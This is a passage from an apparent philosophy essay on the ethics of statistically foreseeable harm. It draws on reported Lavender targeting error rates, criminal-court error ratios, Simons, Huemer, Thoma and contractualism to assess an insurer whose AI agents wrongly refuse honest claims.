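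This figure is a share of the people the system marked, so it is comparable to the share of the insurer's refusals that are wrong. The Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, citing +972 and its partner Local Call, reports that the system recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks. At an error rate of 10%, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, although not all of them would necessarily have been attacked.

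The magazine also reported that the army set limits in advance on how many bystanders a strike could kill. According to Fortune (2024), the limit was 15 or 20 people for each junior Hamas operative. For a target the army considered a senior official, it reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths, as The Washington Times (2024) also noted.

If these reports are accurate, a family living next door to a junior operative were bystanders in the doctrine's ordinary sense, because the strike would have succeeded even if they had been out. But a man whom the system wrongly marked was the intended target, since the officer who approved the strike meant to kill him and was wrong about who he was. The army could say only that its policy was to kill militants and that killing him did nothing to advance that policy.

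The strike was aimed at the misidentified man, which might seem to give him the stronger complaint, but the difference in what the officers knew points the other way. An officer who approves a strike expecting it to kill fifteen neighbours knows that those particular people are not the target. An officer relying on a list that is 90% accurate may reasonably believe that each man on it is probably a militant, even though it is almost certain that the list as a whole includes some who are not.

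Walzer's demand for care applies to both kinds of harm. Twenty seconds is very little time to catch a misidentification. Fortune reported that the army routinely used unguided bombs on junior targets because those targets had low value, and that some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building. Those choices would be hard to reconcile with a serious effort to reduce the harm, even if nobody intended it. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), go further. They think the purpose of such systems is to produce more targets, not to choose them more precisely. If so, the accepted errors begin to look like the refusals of an insurer that profits from them, since a wrong name lengthens the list as much as a right one.

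The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. They told reporters that they do not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that their analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris reports that the IDF describe Lavender as simply a database, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. The IDF also told the *Guardian* that they direct strikes only at military targets and follow the rules of proportionality.

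Later reporting has supported the claims about bystanders more firmly than the 10% figure. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that the army had loosened its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper found that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Country News reported that the army acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that it had acted lawfully.

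Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the army's systems. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* gives a figure for all deaths in the war. Even if the figure is right, it counts bystanders together with people the army misidentified, so we cannot derive Lavender's error rate from it.

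### Courts that know they will punish innocent people

Criminal courts have the same problem as the insurer, and philosophers of punishment discussed it long before AI agents existed. A court that convicts an innocent defendant punishes that person deliberately, believing them guilty. No court can avoid this entirely unless it stops convicting people.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011), Lee treats this as a ratio of errors that a government chooses through its standard of proof. It could aim for one wrongful conviction for every two wrongful acquittals, or every ten, or every hundred. The insurer protects honest claimants far less than Blackstone's ratio would. Threshold B wrongly refuses one honest claim for about every three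 frauds it misses, and threshold A wrongly refuses nearly five for every fraud it misses.

We could also read Blackstone as saying how bad each error is. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then by the formula from decision theory, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91% confidence. This threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, because the numbers also depend on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is. If the police arrested only guilty people, the courts would convict no innocent ones at any threshold. Neither reading limits the total number of wrongful convictions, so a country could keep to a ratio of one to ten while convicting a hundred innocent people a year or a hundred thousand.

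These predictable convictions are especially awkward for retributivists, who think punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it. Many of them also hold that punishing an innocent person is always wrong, however much good it might do. But any real system of courts will punish some innocent people, and retributivists who support one know this. They seem to have to either oppose all criminal punishment or admit that their prohibition has exceptions. The philosopher George Schedler and the legal theorist Larry Alexander both discussed this problem in the early 1980s.

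A reply associated with Kenneth Simons is that the prohibition applies to punishing a particular person whom one knows to be innocent. On this view, a judge who sentences such a defendant violates it, but a legislature that sets up careful courts does not, because it has only statistical knowledge that they will make mistakes.

This makes retributivism consistent, but it is not a complete answer. A legislature that let courts convict anybody who looked slightly suspicious would still not know that any particular defendant was innocent. Retributivists therefore also need to say how strong the evidence must be before the state may punish someone. They cannot derive that standard from a rule that forbids only punishing people known to be innocent, just as the insurer cannot choose between A and B on the basis of its good intentions.

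### Whether governments can rely on these distinctions

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that if the death penalty deters enough murders, a government may be morally obliged to use it. They took no position on whether it does deter murder. Their opponents might reply that an execution is an act, whereas failing to prevent a murder is only an omission. Sunstein and Vermeule answered that governments are always acting. In a passage Lee quotes, they wrote that the question is "not whether to act, but what action should be taken". A government without the death penalty has still chosen its laws, police and prisons, and those choices affect how many people die.

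Lee agrees that a government cannot escape responsibility by calling its choices omissions, because adopting any standard of proof means choosing a ratio between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. But he thinks Sunstein and Vermeule criticize the distinction between acting and not acting, when their opponents usually care about the distinction between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. He also thinks their argument proves too much. One study attributed 12,545 road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the repeal of American federal speed limits, and on their view the government seems to have killed all those people.

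Enoch claims that the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it has no *intrinsic* moral weight when a state acts, whatever its weight for individuals. One difficulty is determining what the state intends. He allows that states may have mental states, but suspects that we often decide first whether a state is responsible and only then say that it intended the harm. If so, we cannot use its intention to settle its responsibility.

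Enoch also proposes testing whether a difference between two options matters morally by considering whether the person choosing could appropriately ask about it. An official who already knows how many people will die under each policy might ask, "but how many of them will be killed by me?" To Enoch, this question sounds somewhat inappropriate from anyone, and especially from a state. He cites Robert Goodin, who thinks a public official's job includes making hard choices for the general good, including choices that would be wrong for a private person. On this view, an official who says the deaths were only foreseen is evading the job.

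Enoch's claim concerns the intrinsic weight of intentions, so they could still matter indirectly. An agency that regrets refusing honest applicants has a reason to correct its mistakes that an agency wanting to refuse them lacks. Citizens therefore have a practical reason to care what officials intend, even if the intention makes no difference to how bad a given refusal is.

Carol Steiker, another legal scholar, defended the distinction against Sunstein and Vermeule by arguing that a government kills purposefully when it executes someone, but not when it fails to deter a murder. Lee replies that even if purposeful killing is worse, this does not determine how to weigh one purposeful killing against many foreseen ones. He illustrates the problem with a series of cases about a prisoner named Sophie. In one, a guard will free Sophie's five children from a dangerous camp if she kills Bruno, who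 has probably murdered her husband, though the evidence is too weak for a criminal conviction. If she refuses, she merely allows whatever happens to her children and does not intend it. Lee thinks it is far from obvious that this settles what she should do, because she has a duty to protect them.

The state has a similar duty to its citizens, so it cannot escape responsibility for the victims of people its courts acquit simply by saying that it only allowed those deaths, or only foresaw them. Lee nevertheless denies that the state must lower the standard of proof, because citizens give it the sole power to punish on the condition that it shows the people it punishes are guilty. He compares this to a parent who lets a summer camp look after a child but insists that the staff ask before giving any medicine, except in an emergency. The camp must respect this condition even though it will sometimes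 be bad for the child's health. If the state could set its condition aside whenever that seemed likely to reduce crime, the condition would offer little protection against public anger or official cruelty.

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein gives more weight than Lee does to the difference between doing and allowing. In his main example, a rescuer can reach five drowning people in time only by running over someone lying injured on the road. He thinks this would be wrong, and equally wrong if the rescuer were a police officer or firefighter on duty. Governments do have to spend money and act to avoid convicting innocent people, as Sunstein and Stephen Holmes had stressed. But a driver whose car mounts the pavement also has to act, by turning the wheel, to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and this does not make hitting him any more acceptable.

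He also rejects the argument that the state's duty to protect people makes harm it allows as serious as harm it does. A bodyguard fails in her duty if she lets someone punch her employer, but also if she throws the punch herself. The duty adds to the reasons against both, so it gives her no special permission to harm one person for the sake of another. This reply is strong when the state owes protection to everyone involved, but Sophie has a duty to her children and none of the same kind to Bruno. Hosein answers that a duty to protect someone extends only to what we may do without violating other people's rights, so taking a job as a bodyguard does not entitle anyone to break a stranger's leg.

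The distinctions between doing and allowing harm and between intending and foreseeing it have different effects when applied to a court. When the state convicts an innocent person, it does the harm itself, although it does not intend to punish anyone innocent. When it acquits a murderer who kills again, it allows the later death. Someone who accepts both distinctions can therefore hold that the state does not aim to punish innocent people and still give wrongful convictions more weight than wrongful acquittals. Hosein notes that this is one possible justification for Blackstone's ratio.

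### How far the arguments reach companies

Only parts of these arguments apply to an insurer, because it is not a state. Enoch's doubts about collective intentions apply easily. Some board members may vote for threshold A to stop fraud and others to save money, and it may be impossible to say what the company intended. His argument from the role of public officials applies less easily, because a private insurer may pursue its own profits and has no general duty to promote the public good. That argument applies better to a public hospital or a government benefits office that uses AI agents.

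Sunstein and Vermeule's argument applies to an insurer once it has received a claim. The company must pay, refuse or delay, and each choice affects somebody. But unlike a government, a company can leave the business.

The analogy with Lee's argument is closer than one might expect. Customers pay their premiums in advance and then depend on the insurer to judge whether it owes them anything. They plausibly give it this power on the condition that it does not treat them as fraudsters without good evidence. But they could agree to different terms. Some might accept a slightly higher risk of a wrongful refusal in return for cheaper cover, while a defendant cannot make such a bargain.

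Hosein compares the state to banks, churches and sports clubs. Their decisions also have distant effects on who lives and dies, yet we do not hold them responsible for every murder that would not have happened without those decisions, partly because the murderer freely chose to kill. By the same reasoning, an insurer that misses a fraud has not itself cheated its honest customers. A hospital whose agents miss a heart attack has also allowed the harm rather than done it, although it has a duty to treat its patients.

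It is less clear that the insurer *does* harm when it refuses a valid claim. A storm damaged the claimant's roof, and the insurer failed to pay for the repair. Hosein limits the distinction to certain interests, such as life and bodily integrity. It plainly covers a man an army kills by mistake, but a lost payout is not an injury of that kind. The claimant's best argument is that the insurer already owed her the money, so by refusing to pay, it broke a promise rather than merely failing to help her.

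## The view that a larger scale does not make a careful risk more blameworthy

A human adjuster who examines one claim carefully and wrongly refuses it has made an honest mistake. An insurer whose AI agents examine a million claims just as carefully will make thousands of such mistakes, and its managers know this before they start. Kenneth Simons argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that such knowledge does not, in general, make someone more blameworthy than a person who takes the same risk once. In his view, if it is reasonable to take a risk once, taking it on a much larger scale does not make someone as culpable as a person who knowingly harms a particular victim.

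### Agatha, Bertha, Clara and Eleanor

Simons compares several people who expect to cause a death. Agatha builds a tunnel and takes every reasonable precaution, but the work is so dangerous that she is practically certain someone will die. Bertha also builds a tunnel and expects deaths, but she is less careful than she should be. Clara sees a man in front of her car and drives over him. Eleanor knows that continuing the work will crush a trapped worker, and she continues.

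Hardly anyone believes that all four women are equally culpable. Agatha may have done nothing wrong. Bertha is at least negligent, and reckless if she realised how dangerous her shortcuts were. Clara and Eleanor knowingly killed someone, which in many places is murder. Yet all four would be equally culpable if being practically certain that someone will die were enough to make a killing as bad as Clara's.

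Eleanor is the most useful comparison for Agatha because they are in the same business and may have the same motives. Suppose freeing the trapped worker would delay Eleanor's project and cost $10 million. Agatha might decline to buy $10 million of extra safety equipment that would save one life on average. American regulators using the values of a statistical life that Heinzerling criticized would have agreed with her. Nobody would accept the same calculation from Eleanor, although both women would be refusing to pay $10 million to save one life.

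An insurer that tests its agents thoroughly and chooses its threshold with care resembles Agatha. One that skips the tests, or ignores a cheap way of catching wrongful refusals, resembles Bertha. A manager who reads an honest claimant's file and lets the refusal stand resembles Eleanor, though the harm is much smaller. So on Simons's view, managers who dealt only in statistics might still be in Bertha's position, and their blame would then depend mainly on how far they fell short of proper care. If Bertha builds ten tunnels in the same careless way, she does more wrong than if she builds one, but this does not put her in Clara's position.

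### Two ways of making a risk larger

A risk can grow because someone takes it repeatedly or because someone exposes more people to it. Simons has a principle for each case. Under the first, a person does not become more culpable merely because we consider many of their risky acts together and find that the series was almost certain to cause harm. Under the second, a person who exposes many people to a risk through a single act or project does not become more culpable merely because somebody is almost certain to suffer.

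Simple arithmetic shows why these principles are attractive. Suppose an act brings a benefit b and has a chance r of causing a harm of size h. If we judge it by its expected effects, it is justified when b > rh. Someone who does it n times expects a benefit of nb and a harm of nrh, and nb > nrh whenever b > rh. As n grows, the person becomes nearly certain to cause at least one harm, but the balance of expected benefit and harm gets no worse.

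Consider a delivery company with 20,000 careful drivers, each of whom has a one in a million chance of killing someone on any working day. Over 300 working days the company expects six deaths, and the chance of getting through the year without one is about 1 in 400. If this made the company a knowing killer, it could stop being one by splitting itself into 20,000 one-van businesses, none of which would expect to kill anybody. The same vans would make the same journeys and the same number of people would die, so it is hard to believe that the reorganisation could make such a moral difference.

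The example has a limit, though, because the company, unlike the separate drivers, can compare accident reports from the whole fleet, notice that one junction is especially dangerous and send every van another way. An insurer that runs a million claims through the same agents also has more information and control than any one adjuster had. Simons's principles are compatible with expecting more of people who can do more.

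### Why concentrated risks are different

Clara and Eleanor fall under another of Simons's principles, which sets an especially strict standard for knowingly imposing a highly concentrated risk. He illustrates it by comparing a 90% risk of death to each of 10 people with a 0.9% risk to each of 1,000. Both impose nine expected deaths and, if the risks are independent, both are more than 99.9% certain to kill someone. So if the first risk is much harder to justify, the reason must be how the risk is spread, not the expected number of deaths or the certainty of a death. Someone who imposes the first risk knows that each person exposed to it will very probably die, while someone who imposes the second knows that each will very probably live.

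Someone who judges acts only by their expected consequences will reply that nine expected deaths count the same however the risk is spread. The principle is also hard to apply between the extremes. A 9% risk to each of 100 people also produces nine expected deaths, and it is not obvious which standard that risk should meet. Simons acknowledges that the distinction between statistical and individualized knowledge is hard to explain, and he defends it only with qualifications. His strongest evidence is that we firmly distinguish Agatha from Eleanor, but a critic could object that the firmness of our reactions does not justify them.

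American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, draws a similar line. The first section of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, says that people intend a harm if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain to result. Read literally, this means Agatha intends to kill her workers. Comment e rules this out by limiting the second test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a confined area. According to the comment, the test becomes less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the period longer and the chain of causes more complicated. Its examples are a landowner who arranges the construction of a high-rise building, a railway company and a knife manufacturer, who can all confidently predict injuries but do not intentionally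 cause them.

The insurer's agents decide claims from 980,000 honest people over a whole year, so under comment e the managers do not intend the wrongful refusals. However, the comment concerns physical harm and applies to a lost payout only by analogy. It also covers only whether a harm was intended. The landowner who did not intend an injury may still have caused it negligently, and a company may owe an injured worker compensation even if it was not negligent.

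### The time bomb and the limits of the view

Knowledge is not always statistical when the victim is unknown. A man who hides a time bomb in a railway station may not know who will be standing beside it the next morning, and each inhabitant of the city has only a tiny chance of being there. He is still as culpable as Clara, and Simons qualifies his view to allow for such cases.

Unlike Agatha, the bomber has no good reason for what he does, so his act would be unjustified on any scale. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose an engineer sets a timed charge to clear a blocked passage, which is a good aim, and knows that one member of the night shift will be inside when it explodes, but not which one. She still resembles Eleanor much more than Agatha. Like the bomber, she will cause an explosion that concentrates the danger on whoever is there, and that person will have almost no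 chance of surviving.

A threshold can work in a similar way. In January an honest claimant has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongly refused under threshold A. But an agent that applies a fixed rule will refuse anyone whose record scores above the threshold, and those people may mostly have unusual records. Managers who know only the total are in Agatha's position. If they know that the agents nearly always misread a particular kind of record and leave the rule alone, they come closer to the engineer's position, even though they don't know the names of the people whose claims will fail.

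The claims that A refuses and B would pay create a related difficulty. Most of them are honest, so anyone who picked out one of those files would know that refusing it was probably wrong. When human adjusters did the work, somebody saw each file before the insurer refused the claim. If AI agents do it, everyone at the company can end up with only statistical knowledge. It would be perverse if managers could make themselves less culpable by arranging never to look. The criminal law in many countries addresses a similar problem by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact much as if they knew it. Simons's distinction is more defensible if we add that failing to look can itself be careless.

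A larger scale can also change how much care is reasonable. Suppose an insurer can buy a second check on its agents' refusals for $2 million a year, and the check would prevent about one in ten wrongful refusals. At threshold A, with a million claims a year, the check would spare roughly 1,000 honest people at a cost of $2,000 each. If the average claim is for $5,000, the insurer would seem careless not to buy it. An insurer with the same error rate but only 10,000 claims a year would have to pay $200,000 for each of the ten people spared, and could reasonably decline.

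The two insurers would be using the same agents at the same threshold, but only the larger one would be at fault for going without the check. This does not contradict Simons, whose principles concern equally justified risks. But it means that the managers of a very large system cannot defend it merely by showing that it is as careful as a small one.

### Whether setting a threshold is one act or a million

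The managers adopt threshold A at a single meeting. Over the next year their agents refuse 27,800 claims, 9,800 of them honest. We could say that the managers did one thing with thousands of consequences, since nobody at the company had to decide anything further, or that they acted through the agents each time, as an employer acts through its staff. If Simons is right, it makes little difference how we count, because his first principle applies to many acts and his second applies to one act that exposes many people.

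Scale matters a great deal to anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions, which forbid certain acts however good the consequences would be. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed why in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The skier may be trying to kill the ten, or may be innocent and unaware of the danger. Suppose that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person deliberately, but permissible to kill a murderer to save the intended victims. An absolutist then has to say what someone should do if they are fairly sure, but not certain, that the skier is a murderer.

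One answer is to set a limit on the risk. Suppose the absolutist permits shooting when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and in this case it is 4%, so the shot is permissible. A second skier, on another slope, threatens ten other people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, that shot is permissible too. But if the two skiers' motives are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. If the limit also applies to the pair of shots, each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both skiers is forbidden.

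The chance of at least one mistake grows quickly with the number of cases. Suppose a commander accepts a 10% chance of misidentifying each target, the error rate that +972 Magazine's sources reported for Lavender. If the errors are independent, at least one of the first seven targets will probably be misidentified. An insurer that refused only claims with at most a 5% chance of being honest would probably have refused an honest one by its fourteenth refusal. If the 5% limit applied instead to the chance of refusing any honest claim in a day, the agents would have to stop refusing claims almost immediately.

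Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that the difficulty is general. An absolutist who wants to deal with uncertainty seems to have three options. The first is to forbid any act with the slightest chance of breaking the rule, which would forbid almost everything. Someone who believed that breaking a promise was always wrong could never act, since any act might break a promise they had forgotten. The second is to apply the prohibition only when someone is completely certain of breaking the rule, but hardly anybody is ever completely certain of anything, so the prohibition would have no practical effect. The third is a risk limit like the one for the skiers. Huemer objects that it conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which holds that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then it should be permissible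 to do both.

He also shows that the problem is not limited to prohibitions. Some people think that creating a great work of art is worth more than any amount of ordinary benefit to the poor. Suppose they apply this only when a donation's chance of producing a masterpiece exceeds some limit. A donor with $20,000 could support two struggling artists who each need $10,000 and have a chance just below the limit. If we count the donation as one gift, its chance of producing a masterpiece exceeds the limit, so the money should go to the artists. If we count the same donation as two gifts, neither gift's chance exceeds the limit, so all the money should go to the poor.

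Huemer applies the argument to Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to punish someone knowing that they are innocent. Her view faces the same problem as the retributivists', because any working system of courts will predictably punish some innocent people. Heinzerling's commitment against knowing killing also faces this problem if it forbids any activity that will almost certainly kill someone.

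Absolutists could use the doctrine of double effect to forbid only *intentional* harm to innocent people, and tolerate no risk of it. This would not paralyse anyone, because a pilot who bombs a factory can be sure that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he is unsure whether he will kill any. Jackson and Smith doubted that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks absolutists might deal with this by prohibiting only conscious intentions. He considers it a more serious objection that people sometimes intentionally harm someone who is probably guilty but might be innocent, and the doctrine does not specify how probable the guilt must be. Courts, armies and insurers that use AI agents to sort people into groups face that question in every case they decide.

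### Whether the chances add up across different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that moral constraints of this kind protect individuals, so we should assess the uncertainty for each individual separately. Each skier has a right not to be killed if innocent, and each shot has a 4% chance of violating that right. The chance that the person with the gun will kill *some* innocent skier is 7.84%, but no individual skier bears that risk. If each shot is permissible given the risk to the skier it is aimed at, both are permissible together, and the paradox does not arise.

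This reply fits well with Simons's view. It also makes the number of acts irrelevant, since we would reach the same verdict if a single explosion killed both skiers. An insurer could therefore ignore whether it had acted once or a million times and ask whether it had treated each claimant properly, given what it could have known about her.

Still, the reply sets no limit on the total number of innocent people killed. If 1,000 skiers each threatened ten people, it would allow someone to kill all 1,000 skiers, including about forty innocent ones. That may be right, since it would save 10,000 lives. But anyone who thinks forty innocent deaths are a reason to spend more time identifying the guilty needs a second principle that takes the total into account.

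The reply also doesn't stop risks from adding up when they fall on the same person. If errors are independent, a customer who makes one honest claim a year for forty years has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at threshold A and about an 8% chance at threshold B. If the agents repeatedly misread something about her, they may refuse her almost every time. A rule applied only to individual claims would not account for her total risk.

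### Whether risk changes what a person does

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, questions an assumption behind the whole dispute, which he calls the multiplicative model. On this model, we judge whether a risky act is right by multiplying the value or seriousness of what might happen by its probability. This makes sense for consequentialists, who want to bring about as much good as possible, but Tenenbaum argues that it does not suit people who believe in duties and prohibitions, because they are not trying to maximise anything.

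He admits that some cases make the model tempting. A truck driver could save days of travel by crossing farmland where children often play and where he would not see them from his cab. It would be wrong for the driver to cross just to sell his wheat. It would also be absurd for him to think that crossing became permissible when the school holidays started because even more children were about. During the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. If the driver were then carrying food to people in a famine, and the long route might get it there too late, it seems he would have to cross.

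As the risk to the children falls and the need for the food rises, the verdict changes, much as it would if we multiplied probabilities by values. Tenenbaum agrees that probability can affect what we may do, but points out that this requires only that the verdict move in the right direction when the risk changes. A theory can meet that requirement without multiplying.

His alternative starts from the idea that moral rules apply primarily to intentional acts. "Do not kill" forbids a type of act, rather than requiring us to minimise the number of situations in which we have killed someone. Risk changes the type of act a person performs. Driving over a child one can see and driving across a field where a child might be are different acts, and we should not treat the second as a small percentage of the first. On this approach, combining the probabilities of a series of risky acts is not enough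 to show that the series amounts to a killing.

This helps to explain why Clara, who drives over a man, seems so different from Agatha, who builds a tunnel. The insurer's managers adopt a rule for deciding claims, and only the manager who reads the honest claimant's file and lets the refusal stand knowingly refuses an honest claim. But the approach also brings back the problem of closeness, because the verdict depends on how narrowly we describe an act. If the managers describe the move from B to A as merely tightening the checks on fraud, they need a reason why that description, rather than a less flattering one, should determine their duties.

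### When the safer choice in one case is worse in 100,000

Even if scale does not make a justified risk more blameworthy, it may affect which risks are justified. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this matters for the design of AI agents. She suggests that as long as such agents are not morally responsible themselves, we can think of them as moral proxies that make decisions on behalf of human beings, though it is often unclear which ones. An agent might be a proxy for what she calls a low-level agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car or the person whose job the machine has taken over, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control the choices of many machines at once. The moral proxy problem is how to decide between them.

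She illustrates it with a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. The car is approaching a person stumbling at the side of the road, while another car carrying two people is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, the person might fall in front of it. If it changes lanes, the other car might crash into it. The self-driving car's passenger will be safe either way.

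| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one case | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 cases | 300 | 200 |

Thoma thinks that many drivers would stay in their lane even after careful thought, because this rules out killing two people. These drivers are risk-averse: they accept a worse result on average to avoid the worst possible outcome. People make similar choices about money when they prefer a guaranteed £100 to a 50% chance of £300. She thinks the drivers' caution is not necessarily irrational or immoral, but the standard approach to designing AI agents leaves no room for it. Designers specify the goals an agent should pursue and how to trade them off, then build it to achieve the highest expected score, so an agent that counts every death equally will always change lanes.

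A designer who chooses a policy for 100,000 such cases faces a different decision. If the cases are independent, always changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250 deaths, while always staying in lane will almost certainly cause at least 250. The chance that changing lanes turns out worse than staying is roughly 1 in 10,000. Staying in lane protects a single driver from the worst outcome, but over this many cases it makes a worse outcome almost certain. Thoma argues that it would therefore be unreasonably cautious for the designer to choose it.

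She gives a parallel case in which a rescue centre can either save one person for certain at one accident or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably take the certain rescue. Over 100 independent cases, always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

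The number of cases needed depends on how close the options are. Thoma considers a version in which the chance of saving three is only 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. The gamble would still do worse almost half the time after 100 cases, and it would take about 27,000 cases to bring that chance down to 1%. The argument also depends on the cases being independent. If a software fault made every car misjudge the speed of approaching traffic in the same way, the errors would not average out, and a designer might have good reason to be cautious.

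Thoma agrees that preferring the cautious option once but the other option many times is hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rational choice when one person has both preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson raised a similar puzzle about bets in 1963. Here, however, the preferences belong to different people, since the driver decides about a single case and the designer decides about 100,000.

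### Who can fairly be responsible when the two levels disagree

Many writers on AI hold that designers, users and others share responsibility for what AI agents do. Thoma thinks her examples raise a problem for this view. If designers respect drivers' caution and build cars that stay in lane, the fleet will almost certainly kill more people, and it seems unfair to hold the designers responsible for that total, since they were trying to choose as the drivers would. If they build cars that change lanes, some owners' cars will crash because of a choice the owners would have rejected, and it seems unfair to hold the owners responsible for that. Anyone who will bear responsibility for a decision has some claim to have it made from their own point of view. When the designers' and owners' points of view require different designs, no design can satisfy both claims.

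There are good reasons for preferring each level. Reasonable people disagree about how cautious to be, so we might let them choose their own settings rather than have a company or government impose one attitude on everybody. Owners may also feel responsible for a crash they witnessed, which is a heavy burden if they had no say in how the car behaved. But designers determine thousands of choices at once, and to adopt the driver's point of view they would have to ignore what they know about the total. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin add that luck partly determines which owners' cars end up in dangerous situations, so it would be unfair to single out those owners when others used the same cars in the same way. They propose that all users share responsibility as a group. Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid this unfairness.

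Her conclusion is most persuasive when others might still blame a person at the lower level. A nurse who relies on an AI agent to raise the alarm may have to explain to a family why it didn't, although the hospital set the agent's threshold by looking at thousands of patients. The nurse might have preferred to check every doubtful case. Only the hospital's totals could justify the agent's silence, so it would be unfair to blame the nurse for it. The insurer's case is different if no adjuster reviews the claims. The managers are then deciding about a million claims and no person decides about a single one, so the managers have no excuse for ignoring the total.

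This removes a defence that Simons's view might seem to give the managers. A cautious adjuster with a single doubtful claim could reasonably pay it to avoid any chance of ruining an honest family, while a tougher one could reasonably refuse. But the managers have to defend their threshold as a policy, and they cannot do that by showing that some reasonable adjuster would have decided each claim the same way, because a policy made up of individually reasonable decisions may be almost certain to do more harm than an alternative. An honest claimant who has lost her payout may accept the managers' defence of the policy and still ask why the total should matter to her.

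## The view that a policy fair to everyone beforehand wrongs none of its victims

A claimant who asks why the total should matter to her wants a justification addressed to her, not to the insurer's customers as a group. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his contractualism around this demand. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and they cannot add their objections together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

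Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. None of them has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, so the broadcast must stop.

Everyone knows that Jones is the person in pain, but nobody knows in January which honest claimants will lose their payouts. Contractualists disagree about what those claimants may object to. On the *ex ante* version, an honest claimant may object to the 1 in 100 chance of being wrongly refused under threshold A. On the *ex post* version, she may object to the refusal itself, with no discount for how unlikely it was.

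Aaron James and Johann Frick, among others, defend the *ex ante* version. Each person adds up the burdens a policy might bring her, each multiplied by its probability. If the policy gives her a small risk of harm and a larger expected benefit, she has no reason to reject it. When this is true of everybody, the policy is justifiable to everybody, including the people it later harms. On this view, nobody has wronged them, because they lost a gamble that was in their own interest.

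### Three vaccines for a million children

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we give all of them the same vaccine. Three vaccines are possible.

| | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis | Paralysis |
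| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children whom we can name die, and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates Frick's argument with numbers before rejecting it. He values a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. For a child called Ann, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same calculation holds for each of the other children, so choosing Vaccine 2 for all of them is like making the best choice for Ann a million times. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, relies on the similar idea that many dealings with individuals may make up a dealing with a group.

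About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, but we could tell each family that we had done what was best for their child. We could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children for whom Vaccine 3 was bound to fail. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

This test may be harder for the insurer's managers to pass than it looks. Suppose that every claim is for $5,000, and that the insurer uses its savings from catching frauds to lower honest claimants' premiums. Compared with paying every claim, threshold A saves each honest claimant about $92 but gives her a 1% chance of losing $5,000, an expected loss of $50. Threshold B saves her only about $71, but her expected loss is just $10. Both thresholds are better for her than having no checks, but B is better than A by about $20, so she could reasonably reject A. If the insurer also passed on the $49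 million that A withholds from honest people, A would leave her about $20 better off than B in money. She might still reasonably reject A, because people buy insurance to avoid sudden large losses, which hurt them more than many small savings help.

### Rules that people would accept until they lose

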